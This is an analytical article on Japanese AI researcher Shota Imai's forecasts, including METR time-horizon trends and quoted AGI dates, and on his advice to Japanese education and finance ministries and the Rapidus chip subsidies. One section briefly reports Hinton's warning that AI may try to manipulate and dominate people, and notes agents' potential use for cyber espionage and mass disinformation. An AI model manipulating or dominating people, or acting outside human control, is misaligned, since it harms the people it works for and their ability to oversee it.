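Going from a 40-hour week to a 167-hour month takes about 2.1 more doublings. At 3.6 months each, that takes between seven and eight months, so AI would be able to do month-long tasks around July 2027. Starting instead from one hour in early 2025 with the new doubling time gives a similar date, May 2027. The range Imai quoted now looks too late by at least several months and perhaps by years, which makes it a good example of his rule.

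The lengths of the time horizons are less certain than the rate at which they double. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which at the current pace would move the date by a little over four months in either direction.

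A constant doubling time may not mean constant progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long 228 tasks take people with how hard they were for 26 AIs. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the AIs. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI is closer to the one METR assumed, so the recent doublings are more meaningful than the early ones.

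Imai calls the trend a scaling law, but a scaling law relates performance to resources, while METR's trend relates it to time. On the same slide as the month-long horizon, he lists the automation of most office and management work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against drawing this kind of conclusion from time horizons. The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. The human completion times are closer to those of a new employee than to those of someone who knows the job. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score.

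Even within software, a horizon is an average. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer would need to know which third a task belonged to before giving it to the model.

### When he expects AGI

Imai gives no AGI date of his own in the lecture. He shows his audience other people's:

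| Person | Forecast that Imai quotes |
|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, University of Toronto | 5 to 20 years |
| Yann LeCun, Meta | A few years to 10, perhaps not with LLMs alone |
| Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal | Just a few years to 10 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The next few years to perhaps 10 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | ASI in about 2030 or 2031 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | As early as 2026 |

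The slide lists LeCun twice, but the second entry gives Bengio's university and is clearly meant for Bengio. Altman's date is for superintelligence, and Amodei's is only the earliest he considers possible, so neither is directly comparable to the other dates.

Imai's August 2024 forecast is the closest he comes to giving a date for AGI. He predicted that AI would surpass people in almost every white-collar ability within five years, or by August 2029. Such AI would count as AGI on a common definition, but he did not use the term there and might define it more strictly, for instance by including physical work.

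Three of the six people in the table run companies that sell AI. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers regarded such claims from company leaders as marketing. Imai seems to expect this objection. He stresses Amodei's scientific training and introduces Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as someone who knows the company from the inside but no longer has a reason to praise it. But Aschenbrenner had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he still had money at stake.

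Imai uses Aschenbrenner's argument to explain how AGI might quickly lead to even more capable AI. Aschenbrenner argues that GPT-2 was a toy, while GPT-4 could write code and pass university entrance exams, mainly because it used more computation. Another jump of the same size would produce an AI as clever as the researchers who built it. That AI could then improve AI, and a century of change might take a few years.

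METR's findings at Anthropic fit the early part of this argument, but they don't show that the acceleration will sustain itself. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, who reviewed the evidence from 2026, found it less decisive than it first appears. He counts the gap between clean test tasks and messy real work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. Imai says little about that gap in his lecture, apart from his point that offices and buildings do not yet suit AI.

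### Jobs and false output

In the careers guide of April 2024, Imai told school pupils that AI would affect nearly all office work but would not simply take people's jobs. People would still have to instruct AI, check its output for errors, and take responsibility for the work. AI might let anyone, whatever their ability, produce 60 to 80% of what a job requires. Differences in skill would then matter less, and character and communication more. He also expected many new jobs, though nobody could yet say which.

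In his June 2025 lecture, Imai was less reassuring. He expected agents to automate most work that people do entirely on computers, giving people more free time but also exposing them to competition and unemployment. The difference in tone may be partly because he was speaking to officials rather than teenagers. The technology had also changed. Agents that plan their own steps need fewer instructions, which weakens the first of his three reasons for keeping people.

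Checking the output of models remains important as long as it includes false statements. Imai asked the education ministry's panel whether such statements might be impossible to prevent because of how language models work. He worried that children would learn things that were not true. Agents make the problem more serious in one respect, because an early mistake can affect every later step before a person looks at the result.

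He also told the panel that people's role would be to find problems worth solving, because AI would be better at solving existing ones. METR's tests two years later fit this division well. But that role may not protect many jobs, since most employees spend far more time solving problems they are given than finding new ones.

### Misuse and loss of control

In the lecture, Imai lists two dangerous uses of agents that can work for a long time without help: long and accurate cyber espionage, and information warfare and disinformation on a scale beyond people's ability to monitor. He lists both alongside Nobel-level research as things that agents will become able to do. Grouping them is sound, since the ability to keep to a plan for weeks is equally useful for spying and research. He does not discuss defences there.

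Imai relies on Hinton when discussing loss of control. He quotes Hinton as saying that AI may eventually try to manipulate and dominate people, that it can reproduce any human ability, and that we are at a turning point in history. Imai presents Hinton as the highest authority in the field, but doesn't say whether he shares Hinton's fear or how likely he thinks such an outcome is.

His use of Aschenbrenner is more one-sided. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, whose job was to find ways of controlling AI more capable than people, and his essay *Situational Awareness* argues at length that this problem is unsolved. Imai mentions the team as a credential and takes only the argument about speed from the essay. When he brings up alignment himself, he describes it as the early use of reinforcement learning to keep a model's answers ethical, a much smaller task than controlling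 an AI cleverer than its makers.

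## His advice to the Japanese government and his influence

Imai passed on Hinton's warnings about losing control of AI to the Ministry of Finance without adding policy advice. His policy advice to public bodies has mostly been about what schools should teach and how Japan can compete in AI.

### Knowledge before AI skills

Imai addressed the education ministry's panel as an outside speaker in August 2024. Besides giving his three forecasts, he argued that every pupil should master what compulsory education teaches, with only a minimum of AI literacy on top. He was disagreeing with a popular view that people who use AI well will take the jobs of people who don't, and that schools should therefore put AI skills ahead of the traditional subjects.

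He reasoned that the results of generative AI depend heavily on the person using it, whereas an image-recognition system or a game-playing program works equally well for a primary school pupil and an AI researcher. Someone who knows little about a subject will struggle to ask a good question or judge the answer. He suggested letting pupils use AI at the start of a unit and again at the end, so that they notice how much more they can do with it after learning the material.

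He also suggested that pupils could practise spoken English with a voice model or use AI to turn photographs of the blackboard into text, and that schools handling sensitive data could run small models on their own devices. He recommended using AI to write personalised practice questions only in areas where factual errors matter little. He thought AI might give pupils the confidence to try something new, such as programming an app, but that they might also feel powerless once it outperformed them on every test.

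The most detailed published criticism of Shota Imai's advice came from the cognitive scientist Mutsumi Imai, who also disputed his white-collar forecast. Her comments are unsigned, but the education ministry's agenda, *初等中等教育段階における生成AIの利活用に関する検討会議 第3回 議事次第* (2024), lists them as a submission from "member Imai", and she is the only Imai on the ministry's list of panel members.

She doubted that children would feel powerless. She thought they would more likely welcome an easy way to get answers, and that this would harm how they learn. She fully agreed with two of his points, apparently those about securing basic knowledge and preparing pupils to find problems. But she estimated that 60 to 70% of a typical class lacked that basic knowledge. In her slides, she describes a similar figure as her impression from a test she had run.

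Her objection shows a gap in his advice. If most of a class has not mastered the basics, a teacher cannot tell from "knowledge first" whether those pupils should use AI in the meantime. Imai does not seem to have replied in public. The two held similar views on lesson time. She pointed out that children had become expert smartphone users even though many schools banned phones, and suggested that they might also learn to use AI without lessons.

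### Traces in the school guideline

For the panel's meeting on 24 September 2024, the ministry prepared a summary of the views expressed so far, without speakers' names. Its opening paragraph closely follows Imai's slides. Both mention AI that passes the bar exam and the medical licensing exam, makes realistic videos lasting minutes, and imitates a voice from a few seconds of sound. Both give the maximum length of a model's input as ten million characters, then add in brackets that the unit is really tokens. Two speakers are unlikely to have worded that correction the same way by chance.

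The summary also includes his points that false output may be impossible to prevent because of how language models work, and that compulsory education needs only a minimum of AI literacy. It leaves out his forecasts and his worry about powerlessness.

The ministry then toned down his wording in its draft points for the new guideline, dated 17 October. It dropped "graduate student level", wrote that AI "is said" to pass difficult exams, and changed ten million characters to "large amounts" of information. It also described false output as "difficult" to prevent completely, rather than possibly impossible to prevent, as in the September summary.

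His policy advice is harder to find in the draft. The ministry wrote that pupils need subject knowledge and the habit of asking questions to use AI well, but it attributed this to its provisional guideline of July 2023, a year before Imai spoke. It did not adopt his minimum either. The draft describes stages in which pupils learn about AI, learn to use it, apply it in their subjects and finally use it every day. The draft most clearly retains his description of what AI could do in mid-2024, which was bound to go out of date quickly.

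The ministry issued the final guideline in December 2024. The city of Komaki's summary for its schools lists the main changes, including a principle of human-centred use, a stronger emphasis on the role of teachers, and separate checklists for staff and pupils. Imai would probably accept all of these, but so would most of the people the panel heard, so they are weak evidence of his influence. The ministry has since encouraged wider use, and by its own count the number of pilot schools, including partner schools, rose from 66 in the 2024 school year to 281 in 2025.

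In *"AI for Education" 初等中等教育段階での生成AI利活用に関する提言* (2026), the Japan Innovation Party (日本維新の会) criticized the guideline for depending too much on the skill of individual teachers. The party compared it to telling people to drive safely on an unpaved road without guardrails. Imai's advice has the same weakness, since he told the panel what pupils should know but gave few rules about what they should not do with AI.

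### The white paper and the Rapidus bill

Imai's part in the government's 2024 white paper on information and communications was probably small. He lists it under the heading "supervision and cooperation" (監修・協力) and does not specify which he did. The communications minister's foreword, *令和6年版 情報通信白書の公表にあたって* (2024), describes two special features, one on the Noto earthquake and one on living with AI and other digital technology. Imai presumably helped with the second.

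The white paper's chapter on future policy mentions that people expect AGI in the near future and that some predict AI will surpass humanity by 2045 or earlier. Both claims were already familiar in 2024. Imai's forecast to the schools panel, about a month after the white paper came out, was much bolder. If he advised on that passage, the ministry kept to vaguer and more conventional dates.

On a slide of recent activities, Imai writes that the Diet called him as an expert witness on the "Rapidus bill" in April 2025. His appearance is hard to assess because he doesn't name the chamber or committee, or say what he argued, whether he supported the bill, what he was asked or who else testified.

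Rapidus is a company founded to make advanced chips in Japan, with Toyota and Sony among its shareholders. It plans to make chips of the 2-nanometre generation and needs about five trillion yen to reach mass production. In its outline of the bill, the industry ministry justified public support by citing the rapid growth in the computing that generative AI requires. The bill let a government agency, the IPA, buy shares in a chipmaker and guarantee its debts, and created a new kind of government bond to help pay for this. It also covered servers and training for digital workers.

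The government had made its main decisions before Imai testified. The Cabinet approved the bill on 7 February, as Chiang and Li (2025) report in *Japan approves Rapidus investment plan with tax incentives, new semiconductor bonds*. On 31 March the industry ministry promised Rapidus up to 802.5 billion yen more, bringing the total to 1.7225 trillion, according to Jiji Press's *ラピダスに追加支援8025億円 半導体支援で25年度* (2025). Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Tatsumi* (2025) reports that the Communist lawmaker Kotaro Tatsumi objected in February to spending taxpayers' money on chips that might go into American weapons.

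The bill became law, and the government has used it much as the February outline described. A committee of outside experts assessed Rapidus's plan in October 2025. Rapidus was the only applicant, according to the industry ministry's minutes, *第5回 産業構造審議会 商務流通情報分科会 次世代半導体等小委員会* (2025). Imai was not on the committee. His testimony may have helped some legislators decide, but no feature of the law can be traced to him.

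### DeepSeek and Japan's chances

Imai made his fullest argument about Japanese industry at the Ministry of Finance in June 2025. He said that from the start of the generative AI boom in 2022 to the end of 2024, Japan had not even reached the starting line. In his view, the country had the technical skill, as its cars, home electronics and games had shown, but couldn't afford the investment. He said its rivals had nearly a hundred times as many AI chips, and he compared the contest to fighting a jet with a bamboo spear.

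Imai thought this obstacle had been removed because gains from larger training runs had slowed and DeepSeek had released R1 openly. He put the cost of OpenAI's comparable o1 at tens of billions of yen, and said people now believed that an equally good model could cost a few dozen times less. He therefore thought Japan could use its skill, ingenuity and culture to compete at the forefront of AI. He expected parts of AI to become small, open and cheap enough for new companies to grow to the size of Google or Amazon.

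Imai exaggerates how far behind Japan was. In February 2024, eleven months before R1, the industry ministry began paying for Japanese developers' computing through a programme called GENIAC. The ministry reports that more than 300 people gained experience of building models in the first round and that some results were world-class, though the second claim needs some caution because the ministry funded the work. According to a July 2025 report on the government's white paper, Japan also ranked ninth in Stanford University's comparison of countries' AI strength for 2023. That was still behind South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

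His own earlier slides also weaken the claim that DeepSeek changed everything. In August 2024, he told the education ministry's panel that open models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 had almost caught up with the best closed ones. He said that anyone with the right resources could now build a strong model, and that the era of OpenAI's dominance was over. If he was right, Japan already had good open models to build on five months before R1. DeepSeek's openly published method for training a model to reason was important, but it was a smaller change than he suggested in 2025.

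A larger problem is that a published method is available to everyone. If a new technique makes training thirty times cheaper, a Japanese start-up can afford a model it could not build before. But a company with a hundred times as many chips can use the same technique and still do a hundred times as much computation. The scaling law that Imai relies on gives a rough idea of what this is worth. With the exponent of 0.050 for total computation, the richer company's loss would be

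100^−0.05 ≈ 0.79

times the poorer company's, or about 21% lower. This is a difference in predicting text, not in ability, and it assumes that both use equally good chips for the same length of time and train equally well. Still, on Imai's own theory of progress, open methods make it cheaper to enter the race without closing the gap to the leader.

Events since then support this distinction. OpenAI spent several million dollars on a single result in its work on the Millennium Prize problem. A Japanese laboratory can copy a published training method, but it would still have to pay for that much computing. It would also depend on foreign companies continuing to release their best work, since the models Imai based his argument on came from Meta, Google and DeepSeek.

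Japan also had more money than he implied. By the time of the lecture, the government had promised Rapidus dozens of times what he thought o1 had cost. It chose to put most of that money into making chips, which may be sensible long-term policy but does not give today's developers more computing power.

Rapidus has made progress, but this does not yet show whether his argument is right. In February 2026 the government invested 100 billion yen and private companies 167.6 billion, more than the 130 billion originally expected from them. The industry ministry's *第8回 次世代半導体等小委員会* (2026), a presentation from April, described mass production, positive cash flow and a stock-market listing as still to come. The company aims to start mass production in 2027.

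That spring the government announced more money for Rapidus to test prototypes and raise the proportion of chips that work. Digital Today's *Japan to inject about 6 trillion won into Rapidus* puts cumulative support at 2.35 trillion yen, not counting the government's shares. A factory at this stage cannot have done much for Japanese AI models, so their achievements by the end of 2026 are not evidence for or against the subsidies.

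Imai told the Ministry of Finance that conditions were right for Japan, but he did not name a field where it could win, beyond a general appeal to its technology and culture. The government was still deciding this in February 2026, eight months after his lecture, when it held the first meeting of a working group on AI and chips. The official summary records a call to assess the fields numerically before choosing which to prioritise.

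### Reach and influence

Imai's former supervisor Matsuo attended that meeting, as did the president of Rapidus and a co-founder of Sakana AI, but Imai did not. The attendance is a useful guide to who has regular access to policymakers. Officials seem to look to Imai to explain the technology, and to professors and company heads for continuing advice. Likewise, for the school guideline, the ministry used his account of what AI could do more than his views on teaching.

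His influence on the public is harder to trace. Reviewers have recommended his book and schools have used his careers advice, but neither shows that readers changed what they did. National figures can't show this either, although AI use has grown quickly since the book came out. The share of people in Japan who had ever used generative AI rose from 9.1% in the 2024 white paper (Jiji Press, *生成AI、企業の47%利用 欧米と開き*, 2024) to 26.7% a year later.

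客観日本's *生成AI利用者この1年で倍増 中国、米国、ドイツとの差依然大* (2026) gives the latest figure as 58.8%, from an online survey of 1,236 people in January and February 2026. The survey included 15- to 19-year-olds for the first time. Without them the figure is 52.2%, which is 25.5 percentage points higher than a year earlier. The sample came from a survey company's online panel and left out people aged 70 and over, who probably use AI less, so the share of the whole population is likely lower.

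Japan has roughly 75 million people aged 20 to 69, and 25.5% of them is about 19 million. Even if each of the 100,000 copies of Imai's book had produced a new user that year, those users would account for about half a percent of the increase. His television appearances reach more people, but over the same period the tools improved and companies built them into phones and office software. To separate his effect from the effect of those changes, a survey would have to compare people who had read or watched him with similar people who had not.
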